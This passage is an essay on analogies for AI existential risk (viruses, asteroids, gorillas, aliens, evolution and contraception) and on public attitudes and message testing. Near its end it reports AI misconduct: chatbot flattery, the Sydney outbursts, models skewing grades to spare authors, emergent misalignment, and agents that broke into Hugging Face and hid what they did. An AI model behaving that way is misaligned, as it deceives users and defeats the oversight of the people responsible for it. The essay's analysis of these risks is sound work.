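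The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared AI to an engineered virus for a different reason, which is that a virus becomes harder to contain after it gets out. A collapsed bridge does no more damage while engineers study the wreckage, but an escaped virus keeps spreading, so every day of delay makes the problem bigger. This helps explain why an AI failure might be irreversible if the system can copy itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* points out that AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. However, the most capable models need powerful chips, which limits where copies could run.

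Early 2020 is useful for explaining exponential growth. If a quantity starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

A hundred infections that double every three days become about 100,000 in a month. People who looked at the first hundred and saw a small problem had the right count but missed how fast it was growing. At the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the complexity of the tasks AI can do grows three to eight times in a year, so anyone who judges AI by what it could do a year ago may be badly out of date.

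AI progress differs from the spread of a virus in two ways that limit the comparison. When infections doubled, so did the number of sick people, but AI doesn't become twice as dangerous when the complexity of the tasks it can do doubles. A virus also spreads unless people act to stop it, whereas AI improves because companies keep paying for chips and research, and progress would slow if they stopped. Epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, and their early growth doesn't show how high they will peak. A sceptic can fairly argue that AI progress will also reach a limit, and that its growth so far doesn't show where.

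### Manheim and Byrnes on whether biorisk is a bad analogy

David Manheim had defended explicit analogies against Matthew Barnett, but in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* he argues that comparing AI risk to biorisk does more harm than good. He compares the two risks in three respects.

- **What the danger can attack.** Pathogens mostly attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are the subject of a huge research effort. AI could attack computer systems, infrastructure, courts, politics and the economy, few of which anyone built to withstand it.
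- **Ways to reduce the damage.** Health systems spend trillions of dollars a year and can turn to fighting an epidemic, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim estimated that work on AI risk had a few thousand people at most and, optimistically, tens of millions of dollars a year.
- **Standards.** Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. In AI, Manheim wrote, nobody had settled what to report, and no body existed to receive the reports.

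Some of these gaps have narrowed since he wrote, and the UN now has a panel that can assess an incident within months. Commenters also disputed his account of biology. One doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood, and another pointed out that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Manheim framed the question. Manheim had written that the disanalogies were more compelling than the analogies, as if one could total each side and compare. Byrnes asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. The two men are almost identical if the topic is animal anatomy, but probably quite different if it is films or exercise. Byrnes thought that comparing AI with pathogens likewise depends on the point of the comparison. A difference counts against an analogy only if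 it undermines what the speaker was using the analogy to say.

Manheim replied that careful reasoners can separate the similarities from the differences, but that in practice people were not doing so. He was happy with some uses of the comparison, such as saying that AI progress is exponential and that Covid-19 showed the need to act early. He also accepted saying that countries will pursue AI, as they pursued biological weapons, because it looks powerful and they don't appreciate what happens if it escapes their control. He strongly opposed saying that AI, like pathogens, poses uncontrollable risks, or that governments should regulate it the way they regulate pathogens.

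Byrnes is right about the logic, and Manheim's own examples support him, since Manheim accepts sentences that state the shared feature and rejects those that leave listeners to work it out. Manheim's list of differences also doesn't rule out every use of the comparison. Nearly every item makes AI look harder to manage than disease, so a speaker could treat the difficulty of managing disease as a minimum for AI. If societies struggle to contain pathogens, which they have studied for more than a century, they should not expect AI to be easy. His worry about practice still applies to slogans, because a speaker with room for only one line will probably leave out the shared feature.

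### Asteroids, and the four comparisons side by side

An asteroid is a clear example of an extinction risk. Lifeboat Foundation's *The ‘Don’t Look Up’ Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* asks readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and suggests that the world would rush to deflect it. An oncoming asteroid is simpler to think about than AI, as UnHerd points out, but astronomers calculate its path from known laws of motion, while estimates of the risk from AI are mostly judgement. The comparison also leaves out competition between AI developers, since nobody builds asteroids or profits from them.

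The real history of asteroid defence is less flattering than the thought experiment. Baum and colleagues find some encouragement in it, because policymakers learned to take seriously a risk that had once made people giggle. They also warn that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make anybody act. The economist Judith Chevalier supplies numbers for this. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that American work on asteroid defence cut the chance of a strike fatal to a person in the United States by about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ over ten years, at a cost of roughly \$3 billion. For a population of 340 million, the implied spending per life saved is

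$$\frac{\$3\ \text{billion}}{340\ \text{million} \times 1.2\times10^{-5}} \approx \$0.74\ \text{million}$$

This is about a tenth of the \$7.5 million benchmark she uses, even though most Americans favour asteroid defence. Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because the probability is more uncertain, the remedy is less clear and countries that hold back give up immediate economic gains.

Michael Bess of Vanderbilt University groups AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as dangers that need planet-wide solutions, but each comparison brings a different solution to mind. The last row of the table uses the same ratings as the earlier table of sources and adds asteroids. The political associations are those in the United States.

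| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Pandemics | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours once a war begins | Decades | Weeks to months | Sudden, perhaps after years of warning |
| Intent | People decide to use them | A by-product that hardly anyone wants | None if natural, possible if engineered | None |
| Visibility | Explosions are obvious, stockpiles mostly hidden | Easy to measure, hard to notice day to day | Hidden at first, then obvious | Easy to picture, and telescopes can spot it |
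| Precedent | Two cities bombed, no full-scale nuclear war | Warming already under way | Many, including Covid-19 | The extinction of the dinosaurs |
| Political associations | National strength, arms control | Strongly partisan | Partisan since Covid-19 | Few, apart from some ridicule |
| Implied remedy | Deterrence, treaties, inspection | Emission cuts, shared targets | Early detection, vaccines, laboratory safety | Detection and deflection |
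| Component claims carried | Competition and collective action; irreversible damage partly | Competition; irreversible damage and collective action partly | Irreversible damage and collective action, both partly | Irreversible damage; collective action partly |

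## Comparing AI with animals, aliens and evolution

Warheads, viruses and asteroids have no goals, so comparing AI with them can't explain how a system might come to pursue something its developers didn't intend, or why it might resist correction. To explain those parts of the argument, speakers need to compare AI with something that has a mind, or with a process that produces minds. They have used gorillas, tiger cubs, aliens, an actress, a genie and human evolution. However, listeners already have firm ideas about what a tiger or an alien wants, and they may assume that AI will want the same.

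### Gorillas and the hominid-god

Computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on human decisions about logging, farming and conservation. In the analogy, humanity is in the gorillas' position and a superintelligent system is in ours. Most people who clear gorilla habitat just want the land and have nothing against gorillas, so the analogy is a good way to explain that an AI would not need to hate people to take over.

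An obvious reply to the gorilla analogy is that gorillas still exist. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticizes the book for not compellingly explaining why humans keep monkeys around. A reader commented in response that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. Both points are fair, and gorillas are a much clearer example of a species losing control of its future than of extinction.

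The main disanalogy is that gorillas didn't build humans. They couldn't influence what humans would want, or test early humans and start again if something looked wrong. AI developers can do both, so the gorilla comparison helps explain what happens if a more capable system has different goals, but not whether its goals will differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable to explain why intelligence matters so much, which Scott Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Gods compete by sponsoring species, and about two million years ago the hominid-god announces that it has nearly won. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see which part of a hominid's body would ever produce rocket fuel. The parable is a good answer to someone who thinks a mind inside a computer could never do anything physical, because the redwood-god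 makes the same mistake about brains.

The parable benefits from hindsight, though. Readers know that humans reached the moon, so the doubters look foolish from the start. But the bacteria-god has billions of years of evidence when it says that brains haven't been much of an advantage so far. Readers wondering whether the next jump in intelligence will matter as much are in the same position, because they don't know the outcome either.

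### Hinton's tiger cub, and his mother and baby

In a 2025 interview with CBS News, Geoffrey Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The cub represents today's AI, and the adult tiger represents a much more capable system. The comparison is best at explaining why good behaviour now is weak evidence of good behaviour later, since a cub is safe mainly because it is small.

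However, the tiger analogy relies on a danger people already know from adult tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The owl in Bostrom's fable has the same problem. So does Ajeya Cotra's young chimpanzee, which is partly why Matthew Barnett accused her of choosing her animal selectively. A tiger's hunting instincts also come from its genes, so its upbringing makes only a limited difference, whereas the equivalent for AI is training, which produces the system's behaviour in the first place.

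Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, and that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. In this comparison, AI is the mother and humanity is the baby. It helps counter the belief that a more capable party must always harm a weaker one, and it shifts attention from how tightly people can restrain AI to what AI cares about.

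Mothers care for babies because evolution favoured parents whose children survived. Nothing similar ties an AI system to humanity, and Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts. Even a good mother regularly overrules her baby, which can make her get up at night but doesn't decide where the family lives. If humanity stayed in that position for ever, it would be well looked after but would have lost control of its future. Babies also grow up, and Hinton's comparison doesn't include any way for humanity to do so.

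### Aliens

Russell has compared building superintelligent AI to "inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever." The aliens correspond to the AI systems, the invitation to the decision to build them, and the slavery to the hope that they will obey. The invitation is the most useful part because it reminds listeners that people are choosing to build these systems. Russell has also imagined humanity receiving an email from an alien civilisation that will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and sending back an out-of-office reply. That version is about complacency, and it works even for someone who has no opinion about whether the aliens are friendly.

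Writers also use stories about aliens to question the assumption that intelligence brings kindness. In a parable in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, humans ask an ant queen's drones why she wants them dead, and the drones answer that she wants to use the humans' resources. When the humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, the drones reply that this is "a you thing". The parable helps a listener see that a mind could be intelligent without sharing our values, but it isn't evidence for this, because the author made up the drones' answer.

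Unlike aliens, AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They can use our languages, tell our jokes and explain our moral disagreements. Developers can also read and change every number in a model, even if they don't understand most of them, whereas we would have no such access to an alien's brain. The philosophical paper *The Selfish Machine* argues that aliens would almost certainly owe their existence to natural selection and may therefore share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI answer that the analogy fails here, because AI systems needn't inherit those vices from a struggle for survival.

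In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, humans play the part of the AI. They receive signals from slow, less intelligent aliens and have thousands of years to work out how to outwit them. The story conveys well what a difference in speed would mean. A commenter on an animated version of the same name objected that the humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI system has only the hardware people give it. To get more, the AI would already need to have taken over part of the world, which is much of what the story is supposed to explain.

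### The actress and the genie

Yudkowsky describes the AI behind a chatbot as "an unseen actress who, for now, is playing this character." The character is the helpful assistant, and the actress is the neural network that produces it. Users often assume that a chatbot is friendly because it seems friendly, and Yudkowsky is answering them. An actress who plays a nurse may have no interest in medicine, and a chatbot's politeness is likewise weak evidence of what the network would do in a situation unlike its training.

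But an actress has a life outside the theatre, with her own plans and a reason for taking the job. Nobody has shown that a language model has anything equivalent. It may be closer to a theatre with many possible characters and no actress. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney in 2023 and tried to break up a journalist's marriage, fits either description. If there is no actress, the danger is that the wrong character comes on stage, and developers would need to make the right one stable. If there is an actress, improving the character could just hide her better. The metaphor assumes that there is one, which is the more frightening possibility, so a speaker who uses it should say that researchers haven't settled the question.

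The analogy of a genie who grants wishes literally, which goes back to Wiener, has aged worse. The wisher stands for the developer, and the wording of the wish stands for the training objective. The analogy is still the quickest way to explain how a system could cause a disaster by doing exactly what someone asked. But recent chatbots usually understand badly worded requests, so a listener who has used one may reasonably think that the problem of machines taking requests literally has gone away.

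Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on the genie analogy either. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, argues that the problem lies in how AI is trained, not in developers making foolish requests. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score, strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the programmer intended it. The supplement points out that training data often fails to distinguish between doing what helps people and doing what makes them say they were helped. A system could therefore learn to seek approval even if it fully understood what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain how that might happen.

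### The argument from contraception

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which criticises the argument, sets it out in three steps:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
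2. Humans didn't end up trying to maximise it. For example, they use contraception.
3. So if developers optimise an AI system for some goal, they shouldn't expect the system to pursue that goal.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay making this case, points out that nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. People wanted food, sex, status and healthy children, and these wants usually led to descendants anyway.

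The book's supplement explains why selection would produce such substitutes. Squirrels hoard nuts, which helps them survive the winter and breed. A squirrel could in principle do this because it wanted descendants and planned ahead, but that would take a brain that understood winter, hunger and reproduction. An instinct to hide nuts could evolve much more easily, and squirrels needed to eat long before they could have developed such a brain. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

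Similarly, our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to nutritious food when the sweetest thing available was fruit, but it now leads us to junk food. A drive that works as a stand-in for a goal in one environment can stop leading to that goal in another. This tends to happen when the creature becomes clever enough to create new options.

Critics dispute the premises as well as the conclusion. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls the first premise technically incorrect and the second at least misleading. Selection makes traits more common if they lead to more offspring in a particular place and time, and biologists use fitness to measure the strength of that effect. If this is right, evolution had no target for people to miss. The essay also treats human history as possible weak evidence that goals carry over well to new environments.

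For an explanation that uses only one example, contraception is a better choice than the book's artificial sweeteners because it plainly reduces the number of descendants. The book uses sucralose to show that nobody could have predicted human tastes from the workings of natural selection. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that natural selection didn't favor eating calories for its own sake. In a rich country, too much sugar causes obesity and harms fertility, so a sweetener without calories arguably brings people's behavior closer to what natural selection favors.

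### Pope's objection: two training runs, not one

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticised the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Soares had compared it to the evolution of apes, whose descendants went from stone tools to spacecraft without coming to care about genetic fitness.

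People often describe modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope thinks this misdescribes what happened. Evolution shapes genes, and each person then learns from scratch. If $g$ is a human genome, $E_A$ the ancestral environment and $E_B$ the modern one, the comparison is between

$$\text{Learn}(g, E_A) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Learn}(g, E_B)$$

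These are two different people with two different upbringings. The worry about AI is about a single trained model with weights $\theta$ that behaves well in the situations it met in training and badly in new ones:

$$\text{Act}(\theta, E_A) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Act}(\theta, E_B)$$

Modern people who love ice cream learned to like it by eating it and finding it rewarding. They aren't ancestral people misbehaving in a modern environment, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better comparison for AI training than evolution.

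He uses the same distinction to explain why human abilities took off so suddenly. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates per second over a generation of 20 years:

$$2 \times 20 \times 365 \times 24 \times 3600 \approx 1.26\ \text{billion}$$

Natural selection makes one step in that time. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, the species was accumulating information about 100,000 times faster than its genes were. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete almost all the results, so Pope sees no similar reserve waiting for AI to release. (The calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more.)

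Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about car safety from a company whose cars explode because insane space clowns used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can ignore that company's record. Although this is an odd way to argue against analogies, it makes clear that he thinks a past failure is a warning only if its cause could occur again. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up rapidly, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but he wants people to study that mechanism directly.

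His account of culture overstates how complete the barrier was that humans broke through, because many animals also pass on information outside their genes, for example by teaching their young or leaving them a dam. Some critics also thought his standard was too strict, because we could dismiss almost any historical comparison by explaining the original case in enough detail.

His point about separate training runs is stronger, but it doesn't refute the contraception argument. Ancestral humans didn't want to maximise their genetic fitness either. They wanted food and sex, and in their environment those wants happened to produce descendants. The mismatch between what selection favoured and what people wanted therefore already existed within the first "training run", and contraception only made it visible.

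Pope would answer that this mismatch was predictable. Evolution can't put a goal directly into a brain and can only set up a learning process with some rewards, whereas gradient descent changes the model itself. The main disagreement is over whether that is direct enough to produce the intended goals, which we can't determine from the human case.

### Breeders, parents and developers

Unlike developers, evolution also has no intentions. William MacAskill, a philosopher who criticised the book, accepts the evolution analogy as a way to give a layperson the gist of AI training, but not as a guide to how hard alignment is. Developers can put a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can adjust one model in detail instead of choosing among random variants, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it away from a desire for power, which evolution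 often rewarded.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better analogy. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, he would expect the process to fail only at levels of ability far beyond those of humans. Dogs are an encouraging example because most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

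A member of MIRI's staff replied with the example of a tiger's fur. Tigers are bright orange because their prey are bad at telling orange from green. Selection hid tigers from their prey but left them conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. A breeder or developer similarly improves only what they can check. Breeders gave bulldogs and pugs the faces they wanted, but also caused unintended breathing problems.

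| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Selective breeding | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | One brain | Genes | The model's weights |
| Who chooses what to reward | Nobody | Mostly genes, partly parents and teachers | The breeder | The developer |
| Chances to inspect and correct | None | Many, but parents can't start again | Every generation | Many, including starting again |
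| Result | People who want much besides descendants | People who share much of their culture's values, with serious exceptions | Mostly friendly dogs, some in poor health | In dispute |

Comparing AI training to raising a child or breeding animals leaves out important differences. Like gradient descent, learning within a lifetime changes a single mind bit by bit, but parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Breeders do choose what to reward, but they have to wait for useful variations to appear. Neither parents nor breeders can copy a mind and test it a thousand times.

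People who defend the evolution analogy reply that no test can safely reproduce the change of environment that matters most, the one in which an AI system could really take control. A fake opportunity might not convince a very capable system, and a real one would be too dangerous. This is a serious argument, but it is about the limits of testing and doesn't rely on evidence from human evolution, such as the invention of contraception.

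### Soares's replies, and what the analogy supports

Before Pope's essay appeared, Soares had already separated several claims that he said people were conflating, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), posted under the name So8res. He hoped it would be uncontroversial that people don't literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He accepted that there was more room for argument about the claim that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way we value genetic fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. He also held that niceness isn't "canonical", meaning that we shouldn't expect other minds to arrive at it on their own.

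The second of these is a conditional statement that many of Pope's readers could accept. It describes what would follow if AI training turned out like evolution, and leaves open whether it will.

Another reply appears in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Doomimir says he brings up human evolution because it is the only example we have of an outer optimisation process producing an inner general intelligence. He grants that gradient descent works differently but doesn't think the differences affect the lesson. The only example is worth studying, but it is a very small sample. If Pope is right about lifetimes, there are billions of examples, and they include both decent people and tyrants.

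Defenders of the book also say that critics have misread it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. On this reading, the claim that alignment is out of reach depends on the further premises that some complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built successors. Yudkowsky and Soares do write that if every complication were visible early and easy to solve, they would warn only that everyone would die if a fool built superintelligence. But few general readers will separate the premises this carefully, and much of what they remember will be the examples about squirrels and sweeteners.

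The evolution analogy supports the claim that an optimisation process can produce an intelligent mind that doesn't want what the process selected for. Barnett, who dislikes the analogy, agrees that it conveys this possibility. The analogy doesn't show that this is likely with AI, because any estimate of the likelihood depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection, which the two sides dispute. It is even weaker evidence for a sudden leap in ability, because Pope has a specific explanation of the human leap that doesn't apply to AI.

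A speaker could say, "Evolution selected us for having descendants, and we invented contraception. That shows training can go wrong this way, but we have to look at AI to find out how often it does."

### What reviewers made of the book's parables

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the most thorough attempt to explain the risk to the public through stories, and reviewers disagreed about how well it works. Transformer's reviewer called the analogies to evolution elegant and the parables often effective, but found them needlessly self-referential and the book a chore to read. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thought the book did a remarkably good job of explaining how AI could end up misaligned, but wondered whether this was the step most people doubt.

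Much of that explanation uses an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and forces them to chat. In more complicated versions, Mink might prefer artificial partners to human ones, as some people prefer fictional characters, or it might discover strings of nonsense that satisfy it more than any conversation, as opioids satisfy people more than ordinary pleasures do. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, a preference as hard to predict as the peacock's enormous tail.

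The sequence works well for teaching, because a reader who has accepted the simple case can see how little it would take to make the outcome stranger. But every version begins after Mink has become superintelligent and can do as it likes. The stories can only illustrate the claim about unintended goals, using complications the authors picked.

Clara Collier is more critical in *More Was Possible*, writing that the book is full of examples that "don't quite make sense". She also objects that the book explains the danger by saying that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand. If the conclusion doesn't depend on how people build AI, the comparison with evolution isn't what supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that two routes lead to the same danger, but they would then need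 to defend each route separately.

Several critics wanted fewer parables and more evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment that the book lacked a detailed account of how modern AI systems work. Barnett and his co-authors' *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticized the lack of empirical research. Transformer, which is much more sympathetic to the book's warning, also argued that the book should have used more of the growing evidence that its concerns were coming true.

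The book also compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, from \$10 billion up to \$1.25 trillion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. The ladder explains competition better than any comparison with animals could, because each climber has a good reason to take one more step. It assumes that the top rung explodes, so it works best with listeners who already accept the danger but can't understand why companies continue.

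### Barnett's picture, and how recent models behave

Barnett expects AI to be very different from tigers or aliens. In his 2024 picture, AI systems are born into human society and people shape them to fill human roles. They learn from our data, share many of our concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people. Developers inspect them, select the ones they want and engineer their behaviour, while oversight increases as the stakes rise. He said this picture was deliberately evocative and not an argument. Critics pointed out that phrases such as "born directly into our society" prompt readers to think of AI systems as children, so the picture needs the same scrutiny as the tiger cub analogy.

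Researchers can now compare these pictures with the behaviour of real systems, which fully matches neither. In the most familiar example, chatbots have flattered users so persistently that some vulnerable people lost touch with reality. The book's supplement describes this as a drive nobody intended, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Collier replies that the motive is hardly alien, since flattery keeps users engaged and makes money. Both descriptions can be true, because the behaviour is easy to understand even though developers who wanted a helpful assistant didn't want it.

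She adds that developers have become reasonably good at preventing outbursts like Sydney's, which were extremely rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users by September 2025. This supports Barnett's view that people can correct what they notice. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that developers don't notice, or that a more capable system has reason to hide.

An experiment by Anthropic is harder to classify. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a transcript's author would be "punished" for a negative grade. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that positive grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models apparently graded to spare the authors. Mercy is a very human motive, as Barnett's picture suggests, but nobody had asked for it, and it made the grades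 useless. The result doesn't show whether the models wanted anything as people do. They might have been imitating a kind grader, and the grades would have been just as wrong.

Researchers have also found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappears if the training examples include a legitimate reason for the insecure code, which suggests that the model was adopting something like a character from human writing. This supports Barnett's claim that AI systems absorb our concepts, but it undermines his confidence that engineering determines their behaviour, because the researchers who first saw the effect didn't expect it.

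The strongest evidence against a reassuring picture is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which inspection and selection did not prevent. The UN's scientific panel saw the breach as combining a misaligned goal with the ability to pursue it. But the panel described agents that knowingly break rules and conceal what they have done, and plenty of people do the same, so the breach is not good evidence that AI systems have alien minds either.

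The argument over whether AI is more like an alien or a child leaves out how capable AI systems might become. Even if Barnett is right that they will have recognisably human motives, they could still be dangerous. Throughout history, people have seized power, lied to their employers and cut corners under pressure, and others could usually stop them because nobody was vastly more capable than everyone else.

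## Choosing comparisons for the general public

Most people who hear a warning about AI have already used a chatbot or seen a film about a robot. They haven't chosen to spend an evening on the subject, unlike the Harvard book talk audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A new comparison has to compete with the comparisons they already use.

### What people already compare AI with

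Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. About 1,000 people answered in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After filtering the answers, partly to remove ones that a chatbot had probably written, the researchers sorted 11,790 metaphors, first with software that clusters sentences of similar meaning and then by hand. They found 20 common groups, including these:

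| AI is like a… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot, including the Terminator | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Child | 4% | Rising |
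| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Few of these metaphors are frightening, and even the ones that sound frightening usually weren't meant that way. When software scored how warm each metaphor was, only the thief came out cold on average. People who chose the genie were mostly thinking of its magical abilities, and people who chose the child talked about how it learns. If a speaker uses a genie to explain badly worded goals, listeners may therefore think the speaker is praising AI. Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%.

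A few participants came up with comparisons similar to Hinton's tiger cub on their own. One compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", and another to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite. But only 2% of answers mentioned an animal, and some of those were about teaching a dog tricks.

Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works but not what it might become. Someone who calls today's AI a calculator can still fear future systems. The study's data also end two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

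### Many people are worried, but few make it a priority

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So someone who hears only that AI is dangerous will probably think of misuse. Comparing AI with a weapon reinforces that assumption, and a speaker who means loss of control has to correct it early.

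Worry doesn't make AI an important political issue either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) quotes its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, as arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

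Concern about AI may now depend more on politics than it did a year ago. In October 2025, Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* found no link between political leanings and overall concern among 403 Americans, who worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This adds to the case against using climate change as a comparison for a politically mixed audience, because climate change already divides Americans along the same line.

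### Seismic's ranking of 18 messages

Campaigners want to know which warnings move worried people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. The foundation tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

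The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message three or four times on average, next to different rivals. If $N$ is the number of times a message appeared, $B$ the number of times people chose it as best and $W$ the number of times they chose it as worst, a simple score is

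$$\text{score} = \frac{B - W}{N}$$

A message scores 1 if everyone always picks it as best and −1 if everyone always picks it as worst. Researchers like this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and best with Trump voters and the oldest participants |
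| Inequality | Low overall, but best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low because of one message, and about zero without it |
| Existential risk | Lowest, and worst or second worst in most groups |

Existential risk did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

The scores are relative. Every question produces exactly one best and one worst message, so the average over all 18 messages has to be about zero, however persuasive they are. Even if each of four messages would persuade most readers to sign a petition, participants would still have to call one of them the least compelling. The test therefore shows that Americans found warnings about existential risk less compelling than warnings about jobs, but not that they found the existential risk warnings unconvincing. It also measured what people said would move them, without testing whether they would act.

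The mental health result shows how much wording matters. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole theme. Each theme had only three messages, so different messages on existential risk might have done better, though probably not well enough to beat the jobs theme.

Seismic ranked themes by their power to prompt action but did not compare analogies, so its ranking doesn't show whether comparing AI to a tiger cub explains the risk better than comparing it to a genie.

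### Three explanations and a film

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction performs so badly.

- **People avoid reminders of death.** According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their existing views and dismiss the message. They suspect that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets off this reaction.
- **People underestimate exponential growth.** A scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic, so it is easy to reject.
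- **People engage with what they can relate to themselves.** Everyone can imagine losing a job, but nobody remembers an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects. Their own results count against the first, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and still did better than existential risk. The third accounts for that difference more easily, since people have seen pictures of what such weapons do.

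A footnote discusses an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States and affected public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. According to the footnote, nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. This is a good defence of the third explanation, but the film still counts against the first, because the success of a film about mass death is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to think about death.

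If lack of personal experience is the main obstacle, analogies might help more than the paper suggests, because they are meant to connect something unfamiliar with something people know. Someone who remembers a few Covid-19 cases quickly becoming thousands has experienced exponential growth, even if they can't calculate it. Seismic's test can't confirm this, but it gives a reason to prefer comparisons with things listeners have lived through over ones with owls and aliens.

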